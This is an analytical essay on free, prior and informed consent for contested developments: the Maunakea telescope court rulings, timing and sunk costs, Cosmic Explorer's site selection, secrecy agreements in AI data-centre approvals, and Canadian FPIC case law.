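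In *Mauna Kea Anaina Hou v. Board of Land and Natural Resources*, Chief Justice Recktenwald (2015) explained that the permit could not stand because the board had approved it before holding a contested case hearing. Hawaiʻi's constitution protects the traditional and customary practices of Native Hawaiians, and the opponents said that the telescope would interfere with those practices. Their interest was substantial enough that due process entitled them to a contested case, with a hearing at "a meaningful time". Because the board had already approved the permit, the hearing officer knew the board's position before any witness testified. The 2011 permit and the 2013 decision also had virtually the same conditions, which gave the impression that the thousands of pages of evidence and argument in between had made no difference.

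The university argued that the 2011 vote was only preliminary, since nobody could build until the hearing ended. The court disagreed because some work had begun immediately under the permit, including a habitat study and a job-training programme, and several other conditions would have delayed construction anyway. Recktenwald wrote that "sequence matters", whether the gap between the two votes was two minutes or two months.

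All five justices agreed on the result. Justices Richard Pollack and Michael Wilson concurred separately, and Justice Sabrina McKenna joined one part of their opinion, giving that part a majority. Under it, a state agency must actively fulfil the state's constitutional duties and may not act merely as an umpire between the parties.

The board could easily have avoided the mistake. Its staff told members in 2011 that the usual practice had once been to hold the contested case first, and that a rule change five or six years earlier seemed to allow the reverse. In a later case about a solar telescope on Haleakalā, a volcano on Maui, McKenna called the new sequence "a major departure" from the board's earlier procedure.

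In Hawaiʻi, then, a promise to delay construction does not justify holding the hearing after the permit is issued. A government that seeks consent after issuing a permit could face the same criticism, because its officials have already said what answer they want. But the court did not address consent; it required a fair chance to be heard before the permit was issued.

### The 2018 ruling and its dissent

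The second hearing was far more thorough. Riki May Amano, a retired judge, heard evidence on 44 days between October 2016 and March 2017 and recommended approval. The board granted the permit in September 2017 by five votes to two.

The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court upheld the telescope's construction permit on 30 October 2018, by four votes to one. According to Environment Hawaiʻi's *Hawai‘i Supreme Court Upholds Permit to Allow Construction of TMT* (2018), Recktenwald, McKenna and a circuit judge sitting in for a colleague signed the majority opinion. Pollack agreed with the result, and Wilson dissented.

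On Native Hawaiian rights, the majority applied a three-step test from an earlier case. An agency must identify the cultural resources and customary practices in the relevant area, determine how much the project would harm them, and decide what it can feasibly do to protect them. The board had defined the relevant area as the telescope's five-acre site and its access road, and found no evidence of traditional practices there. The nearest stone shrine was 225 feet away, and the court agreed that two shrines built on the access road in 2015 to protest against the TMT did not count as traditional practice. The board also considered the area beyond the site and road, and found that the telescope would not be visible from the most sensitive parts of the summit and would not prevent worship there.

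This test suits a people who use particular spots for particular purposes. It fits less well with the view that the mountain is an ancestor, which makes even an empty five acres part of the ancestor's body. The test also sets a lower standard than consent, because it protects customary practices only "to the extent feasible" and, the court says, is meant to leave room for competing private development.

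The justices disagreed most sharply about past damage. The summit is in a conservation district, where a state rule forbids any land use that would cause "substantial adverse impact to existing natural resources", a term that includes cultural sites. Everyone accepted that the existing telescopes had already caused such an impact. Builders had flattened the tops of some cinder cones and pushed material over the sides. The board reasoned that the TMT could not be what made the damage substantial, because it already was, and that the impact would be about the same without the TMT.

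Wilson (2018), in his dissent to *In the Matter of Contested Case Hearing re Conservation District Use Application*, called this "the degradation principle". Under it, he argued, a protected place loses its protection once someone has damaged it badly enough. The state had authorised the earlier telescopes, so the party responsible for the damage would gain permission to add to it. Wilson read the word "existing" in the rule to mean that the board must measure the new harm against the mountain as it now stands, however damaged. He also doubted the promises to remove older telescopes. Three had no date beyond "as soon as reasonably possible", and the board could, but did not have to, revoke the TMT's permit if the university failed to act.

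The majority did not openly adopt the board's reasoning. McKenna repeated a warning from an earlier case that the board may not "endlessly approve permits" on the ground that each new building adds only a little. She relied instead on the lack of cultural practices at the site, the removal of five telescopes, the restoration of an old road and other measures to limit the harm. Wilson replied that this assumed its conclusion, and his argument seems stronger. A list of measures to reduce harm doesn't show how much harm a 180-foot building would do to an already damaged summit. Later events have given both sides some support on the promised removals. The university took down two telescopes in 2024 although nobody had built the TMT, but in November 2026 its regents dropped the ban on new telescopes on cleared sites.

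The dispute about damage also matters for consent, because if harm done without a people's consent makes the next project easier to approve, whoever builds first without asking weakens that people's position in every later decision. Christopher Yuen, who later sat on the board and voted for the TMT, said in a 1998 interview that people who disliked the domes on the summit had "a valid point of view", but that "the basic decision was made almost 20 years ago". The court held that the interview, in which he also criticised how builders had put up one of the telescopes, did not show that he had prejudged the case. Still, his remark fairly describes how an early siting decision can settle later ones. The same could happen with data centres, where a first campus brings the power lines and industrial zoning that make a second one look like a small addition.

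### Why a properly timed hearing did not prevent the blockade

By the end of 2018 the state had corrected the legal fault that the court found in 2015, by hearing the evidence before making its decision. Kiaʻi still blocked the road in July 2019.

The second hearing was limited to whether the board should permit this telescope in Area E under Hawaiʻi's land law. Opponents could call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's, but the board made the decision. A refusal would have come from the state rather than the Hawaiian people. The board was also not responsible for comparing Maunakea with other mountains.

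McKenna lists 19 errors that the opponents alleged on appeal, including bias, unfair scheduling, and breaches of Native Hawaiian rights and of the state's duties as trustee. The list does not include a lack of Native Hawaiian consent, since the law the board applied did not require it.

One appellant did try to raise the question of whose land it was. He wanted a law professor, Williamson Chang, to testify that the annexation of Hawaiʻi was ineffective and that the state has no lawful existence. The hearing officer excluded the evidence. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed, because the US Supreme Court has treated the annexation as valid and its view binds courts in Hawaiʻi. The exclusion meant that 44 days of hearings left out the grievance that, for many kiaʻi, came before all the others.

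The permit also shows how little could still change by then. One condition required the university to consult Native Hawaiian practitioners about setting aside an area on the mountain for religious use, but did not allow this to affect the timing of the telescope's construction or operation.

An earlier request for consent might still not have led to a telescope. Many kiaʻi object to any further building on the summit and would probably have refused in 2000 or 2008 as well. The overthrow of 1893 and the university's poor management would have troubled them just as much then. But an earlier request could have changed the effect of a refusal. In 2008 the TMT's backers could have accepted one and gone to another mountain, whereas by 2018 they had spent eight years on permits for Maunakea.

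### What a refusal costs

Sunk commitments explain much of this difference, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer prefers site A to site B because a facility at A would earn $20 million more over its life. Land and initial studies cost $10 million at either site. Permits and engineering cost another $30 million and take two years, and each year of delay costs the developer $25 million. The first year of construction costs $200 million. If the people at A refuse, the developer recovers none of the money it has spent there and has to repeat the work at B.

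| When the people at A refuse | What moving to B costs the developer |
|---|---|
| Before the shortlist | $20 million |
| After it has bought the land | $30 million |
| After it has the permit | $110 million |
| After a year of construction | $335 million |

If the developer moves from site A after getting the permit, for instance, it loses that site's $20 million advantage, pays again for land and studies ($10 million) and for permits and engineering ($30 million), and loses two years ($50 million).

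Now suppose the developer could override the refusal by spending $50 million on lawyers, lobbying and security. Moving to another site would cost less than that before the shortlist, but more after the permit. The developer's financial incentive to fight therefore depends on when the people at A refuse, even if their reasons are the same and the developer is no greedier.

The developer has a reason to fight a late refusal because it would have to spend the same money again somewhere else. The money already spent is not itself a reason, since it is gone either way. In practice, though, many people hate to write off an investment, and politicians who have praised a project lose face if it fails. Both make a late refusal even harder to accept.

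If the people at A have a veto that no amount of money can override, a late request works in their favour. The developer would pay up to $20 million for their agreement before the shortlist, but up to $110 million after the permit. A tribe with firm control of its land might reasonably prefer to bargain after the developer has invested, if it doesn't mind the project in principle. Early consent matters most to peoples whose refusal someone else can override, which has been the position of Native Hawaiians on Maunakea.

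It was also the position of the LeChee Chapter, whose leaders took notice of the data centre in Page, Arizona, only after the city had approved the land sale. Any request for LeChee's consent would therefore come after the sale, which mattered, but perhaps less than it seems. The land price of seven million dollars is little compared with the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so the developer could still have abandoned the site at fairly low cost. The cost of moving would rise much faster once the developer had a grid connection and permits. The city was more firmly committed, because it had already chosen both the land and the buyer. A request straight after the sale would have been late, but much better than one after the permits.

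Some spending doesn't tie a developer to a site. *Hawaii court backs Thirty Meter Telescope construction on Mauna Kea* (2018) reported that the project's managers kept developing its mirrors and other equipment while the TMT cases were in court, and that they had a plan to move to La Palma if they lost. The mirrors could be used on any suitable mountain. The chips in an AI data centre can also be used elsewhere, but foundations, substations and permits can't. A developer that wants to leave room for a refusal could therefore spend first on the things it can move.

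### The limits of asking early, and Cosmic Explorer's answer

A developer loses little from an early refusal, but one reason not to always ask before the shortlist is the number of people the developer would have to ask. Gordon Baier looked at about 30 locations before he chose Holbrook for his power and industrial complex. Approaching the peoples near all 30 would have taken up many tribal governments' time for a project that would not be built near most of them.

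The other reason is that the developer has little to tell them. Before the shortlist, it seldom knows how much water the facility will take from which source, or where the power lines will run, so people would be consenting only to an outline. Information also goes out of date. Wilson cites a case about a resort on Oʻahu whose developer wanted to build in 2005 using an environmental study from 1985. The state Supreme Court required a new study because traffic had grown and protected monk seals and turtles had appeared in the area. A people's consent from 1985 would have been just as out of date. The TMT's environmental impact statement dates from May 2010.

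The obvious remedy is to ask for consent more than once, as Cosmic Explorer plans to do. This proposed American observatory would detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes and neutron stars send out. It would have two L-shaped facilities, one with arms 40 kilometres long and the other with arms half that length. *Criteria for identifying and evaluating locations that could potentially host the Cosmic Explorer observatories* (Daniel, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the project would look for sites. It lists the TMT among the telescopes that disputes with host communities have put at risk.

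In the first phase, the team uses public data to search the continental United States for flat, quiet ground, and considers land claims, local history and nearby communities in the same search. In the second phase, team members visit promising regions to meet the peoples and organisations there before anyone takes measurements on the ground. The team will run physical tests at a location only "pending community permission", and only where local and Indigenous communities see some value in the project. The results go into a ranked report, which the team expected to send to NSF by 2028.

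Daniel and colleagues say they will follow the UN's guidance on FPIC. Their firmest commitment, in a footnote, is that a tribe may agree to the plans or veto them at any stage, as the team learns more and new options open up. This deals with the problem of deciding with little information, because a tribe can agree to a first visit without agreeing to drilling, and to drilling without agreeing to an observatory.

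The design also gives the team some choice about where to build. On level ground, a 40-kilometre arm would need a trench up to 31 metres deep, because the laser beam travels in a straight line while the Earth's surface curves. Building two such arms would mean moving nearly 50 million cubic metres of earth. In a suitable shallow valley the figure falls to about one million, and preliminary studies suggest that North America has many such valleys. The team can also shorten an arm by up to two kilometres, or widen the angle between the arms from 90 degrees to as much as 115, and lose no more than about a tenth of the observatory's sensitivity. It can therefore move the observatory away from a burial ground, or out of the region altogether, without ruining the project. Astronomers who wanted the highest summit in the Pacific had far fewer alternatives.

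Even so, Cosmic Explorer doesn't quite meet the strictest deadline. The team lists promising regions from maps and databases before it visits anyone, so a people first hears of the project when its land is already on the list. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the list commits nobody to anything and saves most peoples from being approached needlessly. A more serious weakness is that the team expects NSF and the wider federal government to make the final choice, and a footnote in the team's paper cannot bind them. The paper also describes only intentions, which won't really be tested until a people refuses a site that ranks near the top.

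The process is deliberately slow. Each region's timetable depends mainly on how relations with the people there develop, and the team expects to commit a lot of staff and time before it has a site. The observatory could still study colliding black holes if it opened in 2040 instead of 2035, but that kind of delay would be much more expensive for a company racing to train its next AI model.

### The Anacé complaint in Brazil

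The Anacé people's complaint against the TikTok data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará shows what can happen when a people objects after a project has a site. In 2025 the Anacé complained about consultation and said officials had dismissed their concerns about water. A year later the complaint had made no progress, Mongabay reported in its account of the July 2026 UN meeting.

The strength of the complaint on timing depends on when officials first licensed the data centre and when, if ever, they consulted the Anacé. Mongabay gives neither date. If the licence came first, Brazil has a problem under Convention 169, because a government can hardly seek agreement in good faith on something it has already approved. If officials did consult beforehand, the Anacé would have to show that the consultation was inadequate, which is much harder to prove. Either way, a complaint loses force if work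 goes ahead during a year-long wait for an answer, because moving the project gets more expensive every month.

Mongabay also mentions a case in Chile that had a different outcome. After protests in Santiago, an environmental tribunal suspended construction of a Google data centre in 2024 because nobody had properly considered its environmental impact. One pair of cases proves little, but it may be easier to persuade a court that a project lacks an environmental study than that it lacks consultation.

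The Anacé leader Roberto Anacé described another harm, which no permit deadline would prevent. He said the project had begun by "disrespectfully separating relatives, causing fights" within the community. A proposal can divide people as soon as they hear of it, well before any official approves it. That is an argument for approaching a people through its own institutions at the start, so that its members can discuss the proposal together before the developer has privately won over some of them and alienated others.

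### The military data centre on Maui

The last case is also from Hawaiʻi, where the US Air Force and Space Force want to build up to seven telescopes near the summit of Haleakalā, adding to the military's space surveillance complex there. They published a 516-page draft environmental review in January 2026. More than 100 residents spoke at two public meetings, and nearly all said the plan did too little to limit damage to the mountain. More than 650 others sent written comments. In September, the Space Force expected to finish the final review and decide before the end of the year, according to *Maui Residents Anxious About More Military Telescopes Atop Haleakalā* (Nolan, 2026).

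The military started constructing the building from which it would operate the telescopes in late 2024, more than a year before the draft review came out, although the formal process puts comments before the decision. The building, a two-storey laboratory and data centre in Kīhei, on the coast below, will cost nearly $100 million and should be finished in early 2027. Nolan (2026), in *Construction Of Military Data Center On Maui Alarms Residents*, reports that the military settled its plans for the building at about the time it proposed the telescopes, but that few people noticed the building for several years. Hina Kneubuhl, an organiser with Protect Haleakalā, says that presenting the two projects separately let officials avoid questions about how they were connected and their combined effect on the environment.

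The building stands in a technology park, not on a sacred summit, and it could perhaps serve the four surveillance telescopes already on Haleakalā if the new ones never come. The military could therefore argue that a refusal would not waste the whole $100 million. But officials who have nearly finished a building for seven new telescopes have a strong reason to approve them. In 2015 the Supreme Court objected to a hearing held after the decision-maker had shown, by voting, which answer it wanted. The same objection applies here, though the military has shown its preference by spending money.

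The Maui case also shows that a deadline for consent means little until someone has defined the project. The telescopes are still waiting for approval, while the data centre is almost complete. If the two count as one project, construction began before the public had seen the environmental review for half of it. AI campuses can be divided just as easily, because the computer halls, the gas plant and the transmission line may each need a permit from a different authority. A developer could seek consent for the halls after the power plant is already running. To prevent this, a consent agreement would have to treat parts that depend on one another as a single project, and set the deadline by whichever part needs approval first.

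## What makes an agreement free and informed

A developer can ask in good time and still get an agreement of little value. Consent is not free if the people felt unable to refuse, and it is not informed if they agreed to something quite different from what the developer meant to build.

### Pressure and hard bargaining

Consent is free when nobody obtains it by force, threats or manipulation, or through an offer that exploits a people's need. Force is easy to recognise, but the others are harder because every serious negotiation involves some pressure. A company that says it will build in the next county unless it gets cheaper water is bargaining hard, but few people would call that coercion.

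A common way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask what happens to people if they refuse. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves them worse off than if the developer had never come, and an offer if it doesn't. A county that refuses to sell a developer cheap water may not get the data centre, but it is no worse off than before. A tribe that expects a lawsuit if it says no is facing a threat, even if the lawsuit is legal, because it would have to pay lawyers just to keep things as they were.

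The Texas Tribune reported that a developer sued Hood County, Texas, after the county rejected its data centre's concept plan because the plan lacked information about where the water would come from. Planning law often lets applicants challenge a refusal, and counties sometimes refuse for bad reasons. But the threat of a lawsuit puts the most pressure on those who can't afford one. McNeill reports in Mother Jones that, according to Krystal Two Bulls of Honor the Earth, many developers see poorer tribes as easy targets because those tribes lack the money and lawyers to go to court.

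The test also has to start from what people are entitled to, which may be more than they have. Suppose a reservation's water system is failing. A company that proposes to repair it in return for a lease is making an offer, because it never owed the tribe a water system. But if the agency responsible for the system refuses to repair it until the tribe signs the lease, that is a threat, because the agency already owes the tribe the repair. The same applies to Mayor Alameda's argument that revenue from the TMT could support Hawaiian-language schools and homestead programmes. To the extent that the state already owes Hawaiians these things, it can't fairly use them to buy agreement, but any money beyond that is an ordinary benefit.

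### Policing on Maunakea

There was no agreement for the arrests of 2015 and 2019 to invalidate. Officers were clearing a public road, in 2019 for a project with a valid permit, and the state could say it would have cleared any other blockade too. But the arrests showed that officials were prepared to override a refusal, at least up to a point.

That matters for any future agreement. Kahanamoku and colleagues call the "looming threat of arrest" a form of violence, and they want TIO to stop all attempts at construction before talks restart. They also cite an open letter in which hundreds of astronomers denounced the arrests. By the test above, they have a point. If Native Hawaiians expect construction to start under police guard whatever they say, their agreement would show only that they prefer a telescope with concessions to one without.

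The state could fix this and still police the mountain if the governor and TIO promised that nobody would build during the talks or after a refusal. Supporters of the telescope might reply that the pressure runs both ways, since kiaʻi blocked the road and, according to Kahanamoku and colleagues, some are willing to die to stop construction. That does put real pressure on TIO, but unlike Hawaiians, who can't move the mountain, TIO can take its telescope elsewhere, though at a high price.

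### Offers to communities with few alternatives

Two Bulls also says that tribes with large land bases are open to data centres because they need the economic development. McNeill reports that the US Department of Energy calls data centres a "big economic opportunity" and offers tribes technical, financial and legal help.

A community's need doesn't by itself void its consent. If it did, only rich communities could consent to anything, and outsiders would be telling poor ones that they couldn't be trusted with their own land. A developer exploits need when it gets terms that a community with other options would have rejected. One way to check is to compare the rent, the limits on water use and the money set aside for removal with what a wealthier host got for a similar facility. If the poorer host gets much worse terms and nothing about the site explains the difference, the developer has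 probably exploited the host's need.

A developer can fairly tell the tribe about a real deadline, such as a date by which it must answer the grid operator, but making up a deadline to rush a vote is manipulation.

A community that needs money can still say no. The Muscogee (Creek) National Council rejected a proposed data centre by 11 votes to 4, after months of town halls where opponents argued, among other things, that the promised jobs would not appear.

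### The Swiss survey on compensation

Offering money can also make people less willing to agree. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked people in Swiss communities whether they would accept a nuclear-waste repository there. About half said yes, but acceptance fell to about a quarter when the question included compensation. Simple economics predicts the opposite, since residents would have been paid to accept the same repository. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that many people had been willing to host the waste out of civic duty, and that payment weakened this motive.

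The result suggests that a developer who starts by offering money may make residents less likely to agree. It doesn't show that payments to hosts are coercive, because if the money had pressured residents to agree, more of them should have said yes. Residents were also only answering a survey, and they might have voted differently with real money at stake.

It is doubtful whether the finding carries over to data centres. Switzerland already had nuclear waste that had to go somewhere, so a resident could see hosting it as a service to the country. Few people feel a duty to host a private company's computers, so a payment has less goodwill to destroy. For many hosts, money is the main reason to consider a data centre at all. Even so, it seems wise to find out whether people could accept the facility before discussing money. People may also see compensation for a specific harm, such as a new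 well to replace one that has run low, quite differently from cash for a yes vote.

### What people need to know, and from whom

A people is informed if it knows whatever could reasonably change its answer, early enough to use it. This includes knowing what the developer is still unsure about. For example, a company that has not chosen a cooling system should say so, because the choice could greatly change how much water the facility needs.

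The information also has to be in a form that people can use. A 500-page technical report in English is little help to elders who would discuss the matter in Hawaiian or Navajo, or to the many communities that decide things by talking in meetings. The developer has to supply most of the facts, since nobody else has them, but it shouldn't be the only one to interpret them. The community needs engineers and lawyers of its own choosing. It is reasonable for the developer to pay for them, because its proposal created the expense, but it must not be able to stop paying when it dislikes their advice.

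A cultural impact assessment tries to establish how a project would affect a people's customs, sacred places and way of life. Kahanamoku and colleagues call for one that is "viewed as legitimate by standards determined within the Native Hawaiian community". They propose a cultural version of the institutional review boards that check research on human subjects. Its members would hold a range of views, with priority for people who carry cultural knowledge, such as kūpuna. The board would consider matters covered by similar work in Hawaiʻi, including family life, spirituality, customary rights and the economic well-being of Hawaiians.

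Their complaint is partly about whom the TMT's backers listened to. They write that the project's publicity promoted "curated" Native Hawaiian voices, people who were masters in their fields but whose views were not grounded in the cultural practices of Maunakea.

The choice of boundary matters just as much, as the second permit case showed when the land board defined the relevant area narrowly. Whoever chooses the area, the witnesses and the kinds of harm to count strongly influences the result.

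A developer could object that the proposed board would have the same fault, because many of the people who know Maunakea best already oppose the telescope. The objection is fair, and requiring a range of views only partly answers it. But the assessment would not decide the matter. Kahanamoku and colleagues say explicitly that following all their recommendations would not amount to consent. With an assessment they trust, Hawaiians would know what they stand to lose, but they would still have to weigh that against what they might gain.

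### What data centre developers leave out

Communities where a data centre is proposed often don't know which company will use it, how much power it will eventually draw, where its water will come from, whether it will expand, or which taxes its owner will avoid.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know who will use the centre. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot centre told officials that he was "not at liberty to disclose" the possible users. He also said that several companies were interested and that the developer would choose a partner after the township approved the project (Huangpu, *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, 2026). Speculative projects like this are common. Governor Josh Shapiro said in *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) that most proposals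 in the state had no identified end user. More than 100 facilities had reportedly been proposed, but the state's environmental department had received permit applications for only 20.

A developer with no tenant can't honestly forecast how much water or power the tenant will use, but it can accept limits. A people could agree to a maximum number of megawatts and gallons, on condition that any tenant who wants more asks again. These limits would be more useful than a forecast, and they would also cover later expansion. Louisiana announced that one new campus would draw 300 megawatts "in its first phase", a figure that leaves open the campus's final size. Prism, a news outlet, reports that communities often don't hear how much energy and space a data centre would use.

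### Non-disclosure agreements and shell companies

In other cases the developer knows the answers and keeps them secret. Under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), an official promises not to pass on what a company tells them, and the company can sue if they break the promise. An official who refuses to sign may not get a meeting. Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, refused to sign one for the power company Talen Energy and never met its representatives. He found out months later that Talen was building a data centre.

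The wording of NDAs is often vague. Huangpu quotes one between Amazon and a member of Shapiro's cabinet that covered anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". A cautious official will read that broadly and say little. Even an NDA that nobody can enforce may keep an official quiet. Larry Padora, a county commissioner, signed one after his lawyer told him that the state's open records law made it pointless. He still didn't mention Amazon's role in the project until it became public.

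A developer can keep its name out of the records by setting up a shell company with an unfamiliar name to buy the land or file the applications. The Texas Tribune reports that technology giants have used shell companies to hide their identity in public filings. A state ban on NDAs would let officials share what they know, but a shell company can keep them from learning who the buyer is.

NDAs seem to be routine. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia cases they examined in 2025. It also describes their use in Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people where the data centre company Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion campus. State officials signed the first NDAs in December 2024, some of them under the code name "Project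 Lightning", and members of the local development board signed in January 2026. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

Residents held a town hall in June, after the decision. Company representatives and officials told them that an outside study had found negligible environmental impact, but said they would not release it. Because the residents could not check the finding, it did little to inform them, though it may well be right.

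About the same time, officials in nearby West Feliciana Parish were handling a $10 billion data centre without NDAs. They posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on the parish website. Residents know what the tax breaks are, though they still worry about them and about noise and water. This one case makes it hard to argue that no large project could go ahead with such openness, though it doesn't prove that every company would accept it.

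The Muscogee case is more troubling for FPIC than Boyce. The tribe's executive branch had signed NDAs, so it couldn't discuss the details with the National Council, which had to vote on rezoning the land. The developer could truthfully have said that it had informed the tribe's government, even though the representatives whose consent it needed didn't have the facts. Dode Barnett, a council member, voted against the project largely for this reason and has since drafted a tribal law to stop certain officials from signing NDAs. Jordan Harmon, who helped lead the opposition, thinks some members might reconsider if they could see more information, so secrecy may have lost the developer votes.

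### Laws against secrecy

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed bans on NDAs for data centres. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that only Delaware's legislature had passed one by late August 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that hide data centres of 100 megawatts or more. The House passed it 37 to 3 in June, and no senator voted against it, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

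An earlier version of the Florida Senate's *SB 484* would have banned agencies from signing NDAs. The compromise that Governor Ron DeSantis signed into law in May lets cities and counties sign them for up to 12 months, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). Florida already let economic development agencies keep a company's plans confidential for a year, and for a second year on request, but the new law removes the second year for data centres, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

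In Pennsylvania, Shapiro's order of 18 August 2026 bars NDAs on data centre projects for all agencies under his control. It doesn't cover the townships and counties that decide on zoning, though the state Senate has been considering a bill that would. The order also requires operating data centres to report their parent company and their water and energy use every year, starting in July 2027. These reports will help the neighbours of existing centres, and perhaps people elsewhere who want to know what a similar centre would use, but they come too late for anyone deciding whether to accept the centre that files them.

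In October, New Jersey's Senate passed a ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in data center approvals (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026). North Dakota's Senate had rejected a similar bill in September (Erickson, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls in the N.D. Senate*, 2026). The North Dakota bill would have let agencies revoke the permit of a company that had signed an NDA with them. Governor Kelly Armstrong argued that the state's open records law already stops officials from signing such agreements, and that it made no sense to punish a company for an official's mistake. Supporters of the bill replied that the existing law has almost no penalties (Beach, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*, 2026).

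None of these measures would have helped the Muscogee council, because state rules for counties and agencies don't govern a tribe's own officials. A tribal ban like Barnett's would cover those officials. Companies can also give up NDAs voluntarily, as Microsoft did for local governments in March 2026. One of its directors said at a webinar covered by WisPolitics that the company did so after finding that NDAs were "working counter to" its efforts to build good relations with communities. But Microsoft's *Putting communities first* describes buying land as the first stage of development and doesn't promise that the company will identify itself before it buys.

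### Would staged disclosure meet the reasons for secrecy?

Developers have several reasons for keeping quiet, some of them good. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Huangpu that news of a company's interest in a site can affect land prices and give competitors insight into its business plan. He opposes a blanket ban on NDAs but is open to limiting how long they last or which topics they cover.

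The concern about land prices is real until the developer holds an option on the land. The option fixes the price, so the developer can then name itself without paying more, unless it still needs the plots next door. The argument fails completely when the landowner is the people whose consent the developer wants. A tribe that doesn't know its future tenant is one of the richest companies in the world may ask for too little rent, and the developer would then save money because the tribe was uninformed.

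Competition between developers also justifies a short period of confidentiality while a company compares sites. But secrecy weakens hosts' bargaining position too, because their officials can't see what other communities got. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, told Michigan Public that developers control information to gain an advantage as they move from parish to parish looking for the best deal.

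Security is a reason to keep some details secret permanently. Microsoft says it will still try to protect the detailed designs and security controls it submits for building permits. Host communities can decide whether to consent without knowing where the cameras are, but they do need the water figures, which shouldn't be kept secret from people who share the supply.

Wes Cummins, the head of Applied Digital, gives securities law as his company's main reason for using NDAs. A new campus can move the share price, and an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. This explains why the company can't tell a few officials and let them talk, but not why it can't tell everyone, because a plan it has announced is no longer inside information. Cummins would like to stop using NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people".

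Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, defends NDAs by saying they make companies willing to share more with officials, and sooner. She may be right about the first few meetings. A tribal council might also want some privacy while it decides whether a proposal is worth its members' time, and it may have its own secrets, such as the location of burial sites. But none of these reasons requires secrecy to last until the vote.

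Staged disclosure could therefore address most of these reasons, depending on when each stage ends. Applied Digital told North Dakota legislators that its NDA in the state lasted about six weeks, while it worked out whether the project was viable, and that it lifted the NDA as it entered permitting. But according to the bill's sponsor, people near the site at Harwood learned of the project only six weeks before the company planned to break ground.

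A fixed time limit doesn't solve this either. Under a 12-month limit like Florida's, the first Boyce NDAs would have expired in December 2025, four months before the vote, but the ones the board members signed in January 2026 could have lasted until January 2027, nine months after the vote. A people that wants to be informed before it decides would do better to require that secrecy end long enough before the decision for its own experts to check the figures.

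## Consent, consultation and the power to refuse

Suppose a developer approaches an Indigenous people before choosing a site, tells them everything it knows and applies no pressure, and they refuse after a year of talks. On one view, the state may still approve the project because it tried in good faith to reach agreement. On another, the state may approve it only for very strong public reasons. Many Indigenous leaders think the refusal should end the project.

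### Three readings of consent

The wording of the UN Declaration leaves room for all three positions. Under Article 32(2), states must consult "in order to obtain" consent, which could describe either an aim or a condition. Article 29(2) is stricter: nobody may store or dump hazardous materials on Indigenous land "without" consent. The drafters could have used the same wording in Article 32 and chose not to, which is a fair argument for reading it as a duty only to seek consent. But Article 28 provides for redress when land has been used without a people's consent, and it would be odd for a state to owe redress for something it was free to do once talks had failed.

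On the least demanding reading, free, prior and informed consent requires only that governments seek agreement in good faith, which is almost exactly what ILO Convention 169 requires. The best argument for this reading is that a government answers to everyone in the country, and a dam or a power line may serve millions of people who live nowhere near it. Through honest talks, a people without the power to refuse can still get a building moved, its water use cut or a share of the income. It is also much easier for courts to judge whether officials listened than whether one people's reasons outweigh a whole country's. But officials have less reason to listen if they can go ahead without agreement.

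A stricter reading requires consent but lets a state override a refusal for strong public reasons. Article 46 of the Declaration supports this reading, because it allows only limits that are strictly necessary to protect other people's rights and to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of a democratic society". Many rights work this way. For example, a state can force a homeowner to sell for a railway, but it has to show a public need and pay for the house. The protection is weak if the cabinet that wants a project also decides whether the need for it is compelling, because the people affected then have little more than a right to be consulted.

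The strictest reading of free, prior and informed consent gives a people the power to refuse a project. Kahanamoku and colleagues ask astronomers to respect such a power, and Cosmic Explorer's planners say they will. In October 2026 the Assembly of Manitoba Chiefs opposed a Canadian bill on major projects under the heading "No Consent, No Fast Tracking of Projects", according to a news digest by the law firm First Peoples Law (2026).

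The UN Expert Mechanism's 2018 study describes a sliding scale, so what free, prior and informed consent requires can vary by project. On that scale, a 200-megawatt data centre campus on a reservation would almost certainly need consent, while a fibre-optic cable beside an existing road might need only consultation.

### The nuclear waste case in Canada

Canadian courts have recently had to choose between these readings. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved a landfill for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River Laboratories in Ontario. The Kebaowek First Nation says the landfill would stand on its traditional territory. It challenged the approval in court, arguing that the project needed its consent, according to OKT Law (2025). The other side replied in the Federal Court that the commission had no authority to decide how to implement the Declaration. The commission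 had therefore applied the duty to consult that Canadian judges had already developed.

Justice Julie Blackhawk sided with Kebaowek in February 2025 and quashed the approval. Canada had passed an act in 2021 to implement the Declaration, and she held that this "must mean more than a status quo application" of the older duty (quoted in Administrative Law Matters). The Equity reported that she relied partly on Article 29(2) and ordered further consultation by 30 September 2026, to the standard of free, prior and informed consent.

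Although the judge ruled for Kebaowek First Nation, she did not let it stop the landfill. *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (Fasken, 2025) explains that she read consent as a "right to a robust process" rather than a veto. So even on hazardous waste, where the Declaration's wording is firmest, she required a demanding effort to seek agreement without requiring that it be reached.

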